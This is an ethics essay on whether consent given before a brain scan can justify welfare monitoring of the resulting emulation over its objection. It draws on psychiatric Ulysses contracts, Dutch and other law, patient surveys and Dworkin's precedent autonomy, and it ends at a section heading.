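# Consent before brain scanning to welfare monitoring of the resulting emulation: advance directives, Ulysses contracts and the right to revoke

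## What would a person sign before a brain scan, and what would be monitored?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. An emulation of a human brain may be able to feel. Welfare monitoring means using a program to read the emulation's simulated neural states, which are stored in computer memory, to learn whether it is suffering or doing well.

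Permission to monitor an emulation's welfare might come from the biological person who agrees to the scan, in a document signed beforehand. Some people with recurrent mental illness sign a similar document while they are well, with an instruction to treat them in a future crisis even if they object at the time. A person might consent in the same way to the monitoring of their emulation, and the emulation might later be able to withdraw that consent. Very few writers have framed the question this way. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, comes closest, and Bartek Chomanski, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have made relevant remarks. Most of the argument therefore relies on analogies with psychiatry and with a dispute over the lifelong surveillance of people who receive animal organs. It also assumes that an emulation can have experiences, which is open to doubt.

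### How a scan becomes an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match the outputs of the brain they copy, but an emulation does so by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model would catch the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Nothing inside the diary model corresponds to the brain activity that accompanied the diarist's pain, so a monitor could not look for that activity as a sign of pain.

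The work would begin with recordings of neural activity while the signer is alive. After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, remove it and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images each section, software traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct the software's mistakes. Modellers then turn the map into equations and run them. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, call high-resolution microscopy of brain tissue the "most foreseeable path" to an emulation.

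That path destroys the brain because no instrument can image a living one in enough detail. Magnetic resonance imaging covers the whole brain but cannot pick out single neurons, let alone the synapses where they connect. Optical methods can resolve finer detail, but Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that tissue scatters and absorbs light, and that strong light heats and damages it. Dead tissue avoids these limits because a laboratory can divide it up, image the pieces in parallel and take as long as it likes. Newer techniques may replace the electron microscope. One of them, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, but it too starts from a fixed brain.

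The signer is dead by the time the emulation first runs, so they cannot explain a vague clause or change their mind. Any withdrawal of consent has to come from the emulation.

People already sign papers for the first stage, preserving the brain. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page offers forms, online or on paper, for chemical fixation of the brain after death. The standard price is $45,000, and the page presents the procedure as a potential chance at revival. Next of kin can use a second form to arrange it for a relative. A clause on monitoring the emulation would extend these forms to a stage that no one can yet carry out.

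### Where the technology stands in 2026

No human emulation exists. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, roughly 0.00007% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its approximately 16,000 cells. The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen fast, from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, which presents a 2026 review, describes full synaptic mapping of a human brain as far beyond current technical and economic feasibility.

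Computers can already run models with as many neurons as a person has, but such models are not necessarily emulations. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They derived the large-scale wiring from magnetic resonance scans, which do not show synapses, and their software generates the individual connections by rule. Zanichelli and colleagues require a complete map with verified synapses before they count a model as even a minimal emulation. By that standard, CerebroSim simulates a brain in general rather than any particular person's.

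"Digital twins" are different again. Stanford's planned twin will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026). The Warwick researchers use the term more strictly, for a model of one specific person that is kept up to date with new measurements. In both cases, the people who supply the data are alive and can be expected to say so if they want to stop.

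The most advanced whole-brain work concerns the fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (September 2026). The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*. It includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body, so programmers can connect a model of the brain to a virtual fly.

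Eon Systems had already tried something similar with an earlier map. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons, each a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, joined by about 50 million synaptic connections. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from a virtual body to the brain model and a few commands back. The fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom when virtual dust settles on it, and eats. The company acknowledges that only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 command neurons steer the body, that separately trained controllers move the legs, and that what the fly sees hardly affects what it does. It also says the model largely lacks learning, hormones and inner states such as hunger.

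The walking is poor evidence that the brain model is faithful, because a model of a worm's nervous system can also be trained to make the same kind of fly body walk. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes this experiment, by a group led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton. In the same article, Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly." When the male fly map came out, hobbyists had it playing video games within days, and a Reddit user worried that someone was torturing it. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that no one has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that one of the game-playing models had simply been overtrained on a single track.

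A wiring map shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join them, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take or how readily each neuron fires. Kording and colleagues propose training a program to infer such properties from images that also show the molecules at each synapse, but say the training data do not yet exist. Until those data exist, modellers will fill in many values by guesswork or fitting. Linssen and Koene observe that synapses missed in the reconstruction might erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. An emulation could therefore have no memory of signing anything before the scan.

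### What a welfare monitor would read

Simulation software advances a model in small time steps and, as Linssen and Koene describe it, provides interfaces for reading the system's state as it runs. A monitor could in principle read any variable in the model at any step, such as the voltage of a neuron, the strength of a synapse or, if the model includes it, the concentration of a signalling chemical. Doctors have no comparable access to a living brain. In the surgical recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a single probe picked up at most about 100 human neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

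Welfare would have to be inferred from the recorded voltages. Nobody has built a distress indicator for an emulation, because no emulation exists yet, but its likely parts are easy to guess. It might track simulated stress hormones and activity in circuits associated with pain and fear in biological brains, and compare both with the emulation's own baseline. A formula or a trained classifier would turn these measurements into a score. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. A distress score relies on its own analogy, by assuming that activity which accompanies suffering in a biological brain also accompanies it in the emulation.

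The engineers would also have to calibrate the score. They could use recordings from living patients who said how they felt at the time, or the emulation's own reports during its first calm days. Both methods rely on self-reports, so although the score may later be used to overrule what the emulation says about itself, the reason to trust it is earlier testimony of the same kind.

Monitoring might also miss some kinds of suffering in an early emulation, because current models mostly omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that shifts mood and arousal. This is the signalling a distress indicator would most need to measure.

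Asking the emulation how it feels takes little effort, respects it, and would be enough for most purposes. But the emulation might keep quiet to avoid being switched off, or misjudge its own condition, and the company that runs it might control what it can say to outsiders. Reading its neural states avoids these problems, but it also works when the emulation refuses to be monitored, which is why consent matters. If the emulation says it is fine while the score from its neural states indicates agony, there is no third measure to show which is right.

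Much depends on who reads the monitoring data. The operator has the easiest access and the strongest interest in finding that all is well. An independent inspectorate or a relative named by the signer has less to gain from that finding. A program could also check the welfare score and alert a human only when the score crosses a threshold, but then nobody would see the data the rest of the time.

The amount of data read also matters. A single distress score reveals little, but anyone who holds the complete state of the emulation at one moment, together with the model that runs it, has everything needed to start a second copy from that point. A clause that permits "monitoring" without specifying what data may be read may therefore permit far more than the signer had in mind.

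### What kind of document Ana signs

Suppose Ana is terminally ill and has arranged for a brain scan after her death. The papers she signs include a clause that lets an independent body continuously monitor her emulation for indicators of distress.

The person who signed may have given consent, which is permission for something that would otherwise wrong her, as when a patient lets a surgeon cut. She can ordinarily revoke, or withdraw, her consent at any time, with effect from then on. She may instead have made a promise, which puts her under an obligation that only the person who received the promise can release her from. Or she may have entered a contract, an agreement that the law enforces, normally because each side gives something in return. But when one side breaks a contract, courts mostly award money, and they are very reluctant to make a person submit to something done to their own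 body.

Whether the clause is consent, a promise or a contract matters once the emulation asks for the monitoring to stop. If it is plain consent, the monitoring should stop, unless Ana also waived the right to withdraw. If it is a promise that binds the emulation, the emulation would be breaking its word by objecting. People may reproach it for that, but a broken promise does not obviously entitle anyone to keep reading its mind. If it is a contract, it is also unclear who the parties are, because one of the signatories has died.

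In medicine, an advance directive is a document in which a person with decision-making capacity decides about their care for a time when they may lack that capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice, and clinicians judge it for one decision at one time. A person can refuse a treatment in advance or request one. In many countries a valid advance refusal binds doctors, whereas they should take an advance request seriously but need not provide the treatment. A person can also appoint a proxy to make decisions when they arise.

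A self-binding directive goes further than any of these. It is a psychiatric advance directive, a document about mental health care in a future crisis, in which a person asks to be treated even if they object at the time. Most other directives come into use when a patient is silent or confused, rather than openly refusing.

Ana could use any of the forms. She could forbid anyone to run her emulation without monitoring, ask for monitoring but let the emulation decline it, or name her sister to decide. Her current clause does not mention objections. To make it self-binding, she would have to add "even if my emulation objects". Without those words, the case for continuing to monitor the emulation over its objection is much weaker.

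Self-binding directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after a story in the *Odyssey*. Odysseus, whom the Romans called Ulysses, wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be let go. When he hears the song and begs, they tighten the ropes and keep him tied until the ship is out of earshot.

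The name "Ulysses contract" is slightly misleading, because the document is usually not a contract in law. The signer and the doctor exchange nothing, and no one sues a patient for objecting. Where the law gives such a document force, it generally does so under rules on advance directives and mental health care, which differ between countries. The story also fits Ana imperfectly. Odysseus knew roughly how long the danger would last, and he was unquestionably the same man when he was untied from the mast. Ana's clause has no end date, and philosophers dispute whether her emulation is Ana.

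### The self-binding argument

Now let the emulation object. It might do so in three quite different situations:

- (a) calmly, a week after waking, with reasons;
- (b) during severe distress that the indicators themselves have registered;
- (c) as two copies, one of which wants the monitoring to stop while the other wants it to go on.

Someone who thinks that the monitoring may continue regardless could borrow the reasoning behind self-binding directives. Applied to Ana, it rests on four conditions:

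1. The signer chose competently, freely and with enough information.
2. The one who later objects lacks decision-making capacity.
3. The signer and the objector are the same person.
4. The intervention is within what the signer agreed to.

If all four conditions hold, the objection does not revoke the consent, and the independent body may continue reading. If any condition fails, this argument fails too, though another justification might still apply, such as a duty to protect anyone who may be suffering. The following sections test each one.

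The three situations make different conditions hard to meet. In (a), it is the second. An emulation that explains a week after waking that it finds the monitoring intrusive, and can say what it would lose by ending it, shows no sign of lacking capacity, since a change of mind is not one.

Situation (b) looks more like the psychiatric crisis for which the directives exist, but distress doesn't establish incapacity, since people in great pain can often fully understand a choice. The evidence of distress also comes from the very monitoring to which the emulation objects. If a high score were enough to override the objection, the monitoring's own results would determine whether it could be stopped.

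In (c) the problem is the third condition. Both copies have the same claim to be Ana, so the independent body can't tell which one to obey from a rule that lets Ana revoke her consent. It could read one copy and leave the other alone, since each has its own simulated states, but Ana's clause refers to "her emulation" and she may never have imagined two.

The fourth condition takes more than reading the document to check, because a distress score is of little use unless somebody acts on it, for example by pausing the emulation or altering the part of the model that seems to be in pain. Ana agreed to let an independent body take readings, but not to let it intervene in either of these ways.

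## How do psychiatric self-binding directives work?

Bipolar disorder is the usual example in writing on self-binding directives, because people who have it alternate between episodes of illness and long periods of health. During mania, a person may hardly sleep, feel brilliantly capable, give away possessions and take risks that would normally appal them. They often do not believe they are ill, so they refuse treatment when they most need it.

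Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode, other people took his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. His family recognise and report the early signs of an episode, but at that stage P resists treatment and appears to be in control, so his doctors typically wait until he is much worse before treating him by force. When P is well, he thinks they wait too long. For three years he has asked them to detain him at the very start of an episode, although he hates being detained. English law had no established way to grant his request.

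### One directive, step by step

Gergel and Owen propose a directive that someone in P's position would draft while well, together with a clinician who knows his history. The clinician would check that he has the capacity to plan his future care and that nobody is pressuring him. The clinician would also have to agree that the treatment he wants is appropriate, because otherwise the directive may raise hopes that doctors will not meet. In the Netherlands, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed a patient who had asked for biperiden to treat his psychosis (*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, 2023). His doctors did not give it to him, probably because it relieves the side effects of antipsychotics but is not an antipsychotic itself, though he believed they were saving money.

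P would then describe the signs that an episode is starting. His list includes fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Some of these would mean little to a doctor who had never met him, so the list has to draw on his own history. He could also state how many signs must appear before anyone acts. Even a personal list can be ambiguous. A Dutch patient whose directive tolerates "a bit of excitement" told van Melle and colleagues how hard it is to tell when normal excitement has become mild mania.

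The directive would also name the treatment. It can specify a drug, a second choice if the first fails, roughly how long compulsory treatment should last and the signs that should end it. Patients use it for more personal matters too. One Dutch patient ruled out a particular institution because they knew too many people there.

When the signs appear, the clinical team would offer P the treatment he chose, and he may accept it. One interviewee told van Melle and colleagues that a directive can persuade patients to accept treatment voluntarily by reminding them of what they wanted when they were well. The coercive part begins only if P refuses the treatment or acts in a way that prevents it.

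His refusal would lead to an immediate assessment of his decision-making capacity before any treatment by force. The assessors would have to take account of the signs in his directive. If they found that he still had capacity, his refusal would stand, however many of the signs were present.

An assessor can't judge capacity by how fluently a patient talks. Someone in a manic state may explain accurately what a drug does but fail to see that any of it applies to them. Gergel and Owen report that loss of capacity in mania is associated with this failure and with not recognizing that one is ill, whereas in general hospitals it usually reflects cognitive problems. They cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity, and they note that patients often regain it in about a month. The people in that study were already ill enough to be admitted.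 P wants his directive to take effect earlier, while he can still seem in control, and more assessments will be borderline then.

If the assessors found that P lacked capacity, doctors could detain and treat him over his objection. They would follow the directive unless new clinical information gave them reason not to. A tribunal or court would oversee the treatment, as it does for other detained patients, and check that the doctors were respecting the directive.

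After P recovered, he and his clinician could review how it went and change the document. A Dutch patient said they learned more from each episode and could add which drugs were tolerable and which were not.

P could revise or revoke the directive whenever he had capacity, but not when he lacked it. Gergel and Owen argue that a person with capacity must be free to decide, so they reject many earlier writers' assumption that a Ulysses contract must hold even against a competent change of mind. If the same rule applied to emulations, nobody could use Ana's clause to overrule an emulation that objected calmly, with reasons, a week after waking.

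### The Dutch law

The Netherlands is one of very few countries whose law provides for self-binding directives. It introduced them in 2008, in response to patients' organisations that wanted compulsory treatment to be available before a patient became an immediate danger. A new law on compulsory mental health care replaced the 2008 rules in January 2020.

Internetconsultatie.nl's *Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel*, a marked-up text of that law, sets out what a valid directive requires. The signer must be at least 16 and able to make a reasonable assessment of their own interests concerning care. They write the directive with the clinician responsible for their care, and it must state:

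- the circumstances in which they must receive compulsory care, to prevent serious harm;
- the care they may then receive, and the maximum duration of compulsory care;
- the circumstances in which compulsory care ends;
- how long the directive remains valid;
- which relatives or friends the clinicians should contact.

The directive comes with a care plan. An independent doctor or another designated expert states in writing whether the signer has capacity. The signer, the clinician and the institution's medical director then date and sign the directive, and the medical director sends a certified copy of it to the public prosecutor, among others.

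The signer can withdraw the directive before it expires, but only by following the same rules as for making it. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, read the law the same way. A patient in a manic episode therefore can't cancel the directive just by saying so. On a literal reading, a healthy patient can't either, and needs a new statement of capacity and the signatures of two professionals.

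A doctor cannot act on the directive alone. An independent psychiatrist examines the patient, the public prosecutor petitions the court, and a judge decides. Nauta and Meynen (2025) explain in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* that a judge who authorises compulsory care must find a mental disorder and a risk of harm that results from it. The judge must also find that the care is proportionate, which rules it out if voluntary treatment would be enough. The statute's definition of serious harm includes a considerable risk of serious financial damage, so a manic spending spree could qualify before anyone was in physical danger.

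Under the 2008 version, as Gergel and Owen read it, the warning signs were enough to justify compulsory treatment, and nobody had to establish that the patient could no longer decide. Treatment could therefore go ahead without meeting the second condition of the self-binding argument, that the objector lacks capacity. They cite a directive that authorised six weeks of detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included behaviour that is also common in healthy people, such as unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, and a "basic rejecting attitude".

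The current law offers some protection through a general rule that, according to Nauta and Meynen, requires clinicians to respect a competent patient's wishes unless the patient's life is in danger or the patient poses a serious risk to others. But a directive still does not have to specify loss of capacity, only the circumstances in which care should begin.

### Why so few Dutch patients have one

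Very few people in the Netherlands have made a self-binding directive, and doctors rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one. Van Melle and colleagues wanted to interview people with practical experience of these directives, but despite considerable effort they found only seven patients.

The main obstacle specific to the Netherlands is slow legal authorisation. Mania can develop within a few days, but authorisation can take more than four weeks according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a three-country comparison by Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023). A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose case everyone, including the court, agreed was urgent. The nurse expected authorisation within three days, but it did not come. If a patient gets worse too quickly to wait, doctors must use the emergency procedure, in which the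 mayor authorises temporary care. Clinicians who have been through this have little reason to help another patient write a directive.

Some patients never complete a directive. Many clinicians don't know that the directives exist, and one patient was shocked to learn how long the option had been available. Drafting takes time and support that clinics often lack. Some patients have little motivation to plan for another episode, or too little insight into their illness to do it without a lot of help. Patients can also note their preferences on a "care card", which is easier but not binding. Interviewees thought that some clinicians did not see what a directive would add.

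A completed directive can also fail if the ward doesn't know about it. One patient's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team didn't tell the ward for a week, and she went without the medication during that time.

Internetconsultatie.nl's *Wijziging van de Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, a draft bill to amend the Dutch law, would shorten the wait. Once the prosecutor had petitioned the court, the clinician could start temporary compulsory care under the directive before the judge ruled. The clinician would have to find that the circumstances in the directive had arisen and that the case met the ordinary criteria for compulsory care. The bill would not let patients set a lower threshold than the statute does, which P wanted to do.

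Van Melle and colleagues favour a different mechanism. The treating psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts would apply jointly to a judge, who would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

### Germany, England and Wales, and the United States

In Germany, a patient can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance, and the refusal binds doctors even when the patient is involuntarily committed and would benefit clinically from the treatment. A patient can also consent in advance, but this consent is not self-binding, because treatment against the patient's current wishes must still meet the statutory criteria for involuntary treatment. A patient therefore cannot use a German directive to make doctors step in before those criteria are met.

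Revoking a German directive requires no formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense, since a person who overturns their own refusal is usually agreeing to care, which carries relatively little risk. Revoking a Dutch directive, by contrast, may leave an ill person untreated, and the Dutch rules make it difficult. Lawmakers seem to have made revocation easy or hard depending on whether they worried more about treatment or the lack of it. Ana's clause resembles the Dutch directive because revoking it would remove a protection, although continuing to read her emulation's mind also has a downside.

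England and Wales have no self-binding directive in law, but Scholten and colleagues describe a way to come close to one by combining two statutes. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person writes a statement asking to be formally assessed and admitted to hospital once particular symptoms appear and they have probably lost capacity. The assessment takes place under the Mental Health Act 1983. Two doctors and a specialist social worker must still agree that admission is necessary, and they can treat the statement as evidence. The Mental Health Act 2025 adds "advance choice documents", in which people record their wishes about mental health treatment in case they later lose capacity. The Act requires health bodies to arrange help for people who want to make one, and clinicians to consider what it contains. P could use such a document to ask for early detention, but his request would not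 oblige anyone to detain him or give them a new power to do so.

American states differ on whether a person can revoke a directive during the crisis itself, which is the question that matters most for Ana's emulation. Under Washington's law on mental health advance directives, people who lose capacity can revoke the directive only if they reserved that right when they made it. Arizona has the opposite default for mental health care powers of attorney, which appoint someone else to decide. The signer can revoke even while incapable, unless the document rules it out. Signers in both states can choose either rule, so the difference mainly affects people who don't consider the question. Ana's clause doesn't mention objections, so whether her emulation could revoke it would depend on the state's default.

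### What patients, relatives and clinicians think

The largest study of patients' views is a British survey, reported in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021). The charity Bipolar UK sent the questionnaire to its mailing list in late 2017, and the paper analyses answers from 932 people who reported a clinical diagnosis of the disorder. When asked whether it was a good idea for people to state that they want their care plan respected even if they no longer agree with it during an episode, 77% answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 13% were neutral and 10% were against.

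These figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder in general. The charity wrote to 20,134 people, and only 5.6% completed the survey or its version for carers. Respondents also read, at the start of the question, that some people think such a statement is a good idea. The question covered care plans of any kind, whereas in a self-binding directive a person specifically requests compulsory treatment. At least one respondent seems to have been thinking of the opposite request, and objected that a plan to stay at home might keep a dangerous person out of hospital.

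Gergel and colleagues studied 565 written explanations of people's views on self-binding, of which 82% supported it, 7% were ambivalent and 12% were opposed. Among the 463 supporters, 411 said in one way or another that illness distorts their thinking, while only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. Mental health law in the United Kingdom is based mostly on risk, but the respondents cared more about whether they could still think clearly.

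Of the 65 people who rejected self-binding, 26 wrote that their thinking during an episode is valid, and 26 raised concerns about rights or respect. One wrote that mania made them happy and productive, and that their most destructive behaviour came with severe depression. They expected a psychiatrist to press them to agree to treatment for both. A directive based on the assumption that every episode impairs judgement in the same way would not fit this person's experience.

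Of the 193 survey respondents who had been detained at least once and explained their answer, 165 were in favour, so support did not come only from people who had never had compulsory treatment. However, people whom detention had harmed badly may have been less likely to be on the charity's mailing list or to reply.

The interview studies are much smaller but more detailed. Van Melle and colleagues spoke to 21 people in the Netherlands between 2020 and 2021: seven patients with a directive, thirteen professionals and one policy expert. They believe theirs was the first study of people with experience of legally enforceable directives. Most interviewees said the main benefit was autonomy, meaning a greater say in what would happen to them. A psychologist recalled a patient who had requested medication as early as possible because delay could double both her hospital stay and her recovery time.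 Another patient felt "less small" under a plan they had made themselves than under an order an institution had imposed.

Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) interviewed six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals in Germany, and ran a focus group with five researchers, for *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*. The patients hoped that early admission would spare them shame and guilt about what they did when manic. Patients and relatives saw early admission more as help than as coercion, even when it was involuntary, but they were more critical of early forced medication. Support for one kind of intervention therefore does not imply support for another. This also applies to Ana's clause, which permits monitoring but does not cover altering the emulation.

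The German interviewees also worried that doctors might misjudge a patient's capacity. Doctors might wrongly decide that the patient has lost capacity and start treatment, or wrongly decide after the crisis that the patient has not yet recovered enough to revoke the directive. Some interviewees suggested that two psychiatrists, one of them independent, should assess the patient.

Scholten and colleagues compared the findings from the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom without conducting new interviews. Members of the national research teams pooled their results in workshops and a shared document until they agreed on what the findings had in common. People in all three countries mentioned similar benefits, and most of their concerns were practical: directives that nobody can find in a crisis, vague instructions, and too few staff. They said little or nothing about two objections that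 philosophers and lawyers take very seriously: that the person in crisis may not be the same person who signed, and that consent can go out of date.

Van Melle and colleagues found the same silence in their own interviews, but this does not justify their suggestion that these fundamental objections do not apply in practice. They had recruited people who already had a directive or had helped to write one, and who could be expected to approve of it, as they acknowledge. They also could not hear equally from patients at the moment of refusal, the people these objections are about. Finally, patients with bipolar disorder recover and return to their ordinary lives, whereas an emulation does not turn back into the biological signer, so the patients have less reason to worry about being replaced by someone else.

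Objections to self-binding directives remain common in academic writing. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, a 2023 systematic review by Lucy Stephenson and colleagues, gathered reasons for and against the directives from 50 articles. Some authors think the directives promote autonomy, while others think they diminish it. The arguments in favour also include less harm and better relationships, and those against include the difficulty of assessing capacity and the problem of personal identity. A review of this kind can't establish which of these arguments are right.

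The evidence is better for ordinary psychiatric advance directives, which record preferences without a self-binding clause. In a French trial published in 2022, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues studied 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had had a compulsory admission in the previous year. They randomly assigned each person either to usual care or to a group that could write a directive with help from a peer worker, someone with experience of mental illness. Over the next twelve months, 27% of the directive group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the usual-care group.

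The trial did not test self-binding, because its directives did not authorise doctors to override an objection. Contact with a peer worker may also account for part of the difference. Fewer compulsory admissions would be a poor measure of success for P, who wants to be detained sooner. A better measure would be how much of his life is intact when he comes home.

### Safeguards

Drawing on this work, Scholten and colleagues suggested in 2023 including a relative or a neutral person, such as a peer support worker, to protect against pressure during drafting. Gergel and Owen had been wary of giving relatives a formal role, because relatives may apply pressure too, and the patient may become angry at or suspicious of them during an episode. A psychologist in the Dutch study saw an advantage in having both a relative and a professional present, since each can monitor the other's influence.

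Van Melle and colleagues recommend that clinicians:

- give the signer support and the relevant medical information during drafting;
- involve a trusted person both in drafting the directive and in putting it into effect;
- make sure that the people who need the directive can find it in a crisis;
- follow it unless doing so would break the law or professional standards;
- go over any compulsory care afterwards with the patient and the trusted person, and update the directive in the light of it.

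They also call for clearer guidance and efforts to make the directives better known. Gergel and Owen would add a requirement that clinical teams be held accountable for ignoring a directive. Otherwise, a patient may go through the discomfort of planning their own detention without any benefit.

Most of these measures could be adapted for a document like Ana's. The review afterwards is harder to adapt, because it depends on the signer recovering and being able to say whether the intervention was what they had in mind. Ana will have died before the monitoring starts. Her emulation could take part in a review, but it is the one being monitored, and it may not accept that it was ever a party to the arrangement.

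### Loss of capacity and past experience

Two features mainly justify these directives. The first is that the override depends on a loss of capacity. While P can still understand and weigh what he is refusing, overruling him would mean preferring his earlier competent decision to his current one, which would need a justification. Once he has lost capacity, somebody has to decide for him anyway, and his own earlier instructions are an obvious guide. Most respondents to the British survey seemed to take the same view, giving a definite change in their thinking as the reason why others may overrule them. The second feature is that the loss is temporary in P's case. He regains capacity, often within weeks, and can then revoke the directive if it served him badly.

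The other feature is the signer's own experience. P has been manic and detained many times, so he knows what each is like and what he thinks of it afterwards. Gergel and Owen argue that his consent may be better informed than many ordinary treatment decisions, which patients often make about an illness or a drug that is new to them. P also uses this experience to decide what the directive should say. For example, he knows that talk of philosophy is a warning sign for him because it has come before earlier episodes. Ana has no earlier emulation to learn from, so she would have to guess how her emulation would show distress and how being monitored would feel.

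## Why should an earlier choice outrank a present refusal?

Once P had lost the capacity to decide about treatment, his strongest wish would probably be for the doctors to leave him alone. A doctor who treats him anyway needs a reason to put what he wrote months ago above what he is saying now. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known reason when he defended precedent autonomy, the authority of a person's earlier competent choices over how others treat them later. He developed the idea for dementia patients, who, unlike P, do not recover.

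### Dworkin's argument from autonomy

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, points out that we respect even choices that people know to be against their interests. Many smokers would rather not smoke, but nobody may confiscate their cigarettes. A patient may turn down treatment so that someone else can have it. Dworkin therefore thinks that the common reason given for respecting choices, that people generally know their own interests best, can't be the main one. It would also make directives very weak, since people are poor judges of what they would want in circumstances they have never experienced.

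Dworkin answers that autonomy lets people shape their lives around values they recognise as their own, whether or not those values are sensible. He calls this integrity. Integrity explains why a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion and die, even if the doctors think the belief behind it is false.

If the right to autonomy protects integrity, only people capable of integrity have that right. Dworkin asks whether patients can still see their decisions as parts of a life with some coherent character, which is a broader capacity than the ability to make a single decision that clinicians assess. People with mild dementia often can, but in his view people with serious dementia can't, so they have a right to good care but no right to have others follow choices that would harm them.

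The next premise is that a directive exercises this capacity. Someone who asks doctors not to prolong her life in dementia is judging her life as a whole, including the years when she can no longer make such judgements. If the directive lapsed as soon as she could no longer repeat it, she would have no say over the part of her life that may frighten her most.

Dworkin argues that only a fresh exercise of autonomy can cancel a directive. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing transfusions even if he later asks for one, then needs blood and pleads for it. If the man is in his right mind, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if he is acting out of weakness and will be appalled tomorrow. If the accident that injured him has also deranged him, they should not, because he is incapable of a fresh exercise of autonomy. He wants the blood in both versions,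 so a present desire can't be enough to cancel the document. Future regret doesn't explain the difference either, because the man in his right mind will regret the transfusion too.

Dworkin accepts that if a woman with serious dementia pleads for life-prolonging treatment that she refused while competent, her right to autonomy requires doctors to deny it, provided she did not change her mind before losing competence. He concedes that this would outrage many people and that doctors may have other good reasons to treat her, but maintains that treating her would violate her autonomy.

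Dworkin's argument applies only to patients with dementia who made an actual decision that anticipated their present circumstances, so relatives can't invoke precedent autonomy by saying what a patient would probably have wanted. He also assumes that the patient is still the same person who made the decision, and says that many of his conclusions would fail if she were not.

### Margo and her critical interests

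The standard test case for this argument is a woman known as Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease at 54. Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described her in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1991. She read mysteries without keeping her place, painted nearly the same picture over and over, and seemed to Firlik one of the happiest people he had known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin supposes that Margo had signed a document years earlier asking that, if she developed Alzheimer's, she not be treated for any other life-threatening disease. If she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure, the argument from autonomy implies that her doctors should withhold them.

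One objection is that this would be bad for Margo, who is enjoying herself. Dworkin answers with a second argument, about her interests. *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Agnieszka Jaworska's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the distinction it depends on. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a sandwich or not being bored. Critical interests concern whether what a person values becomes real, even if they never experience it. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its preservation, and it still makes sense to look after it for his sake after he dies.

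Margo's earlier wish to avoid a life with dementia expressed a critical interest. Dworkin holds that the interests a person has autonomously defined for herself are her most important, and that they remain hers even when she can no longer understand them. He concludes that withholding the antibiotics respects Margo's autonomy and serves her interests.

The boat example makes it plausible that a person's critical interests can outlast their awareness of them, but it doesn't show that those interests outweigh everything else. Nobody suffers when a stranger varnishes a dead man's boat, whereas Margo would lose years of contented life.

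### Dresser and Jaworska on the patient as she is now

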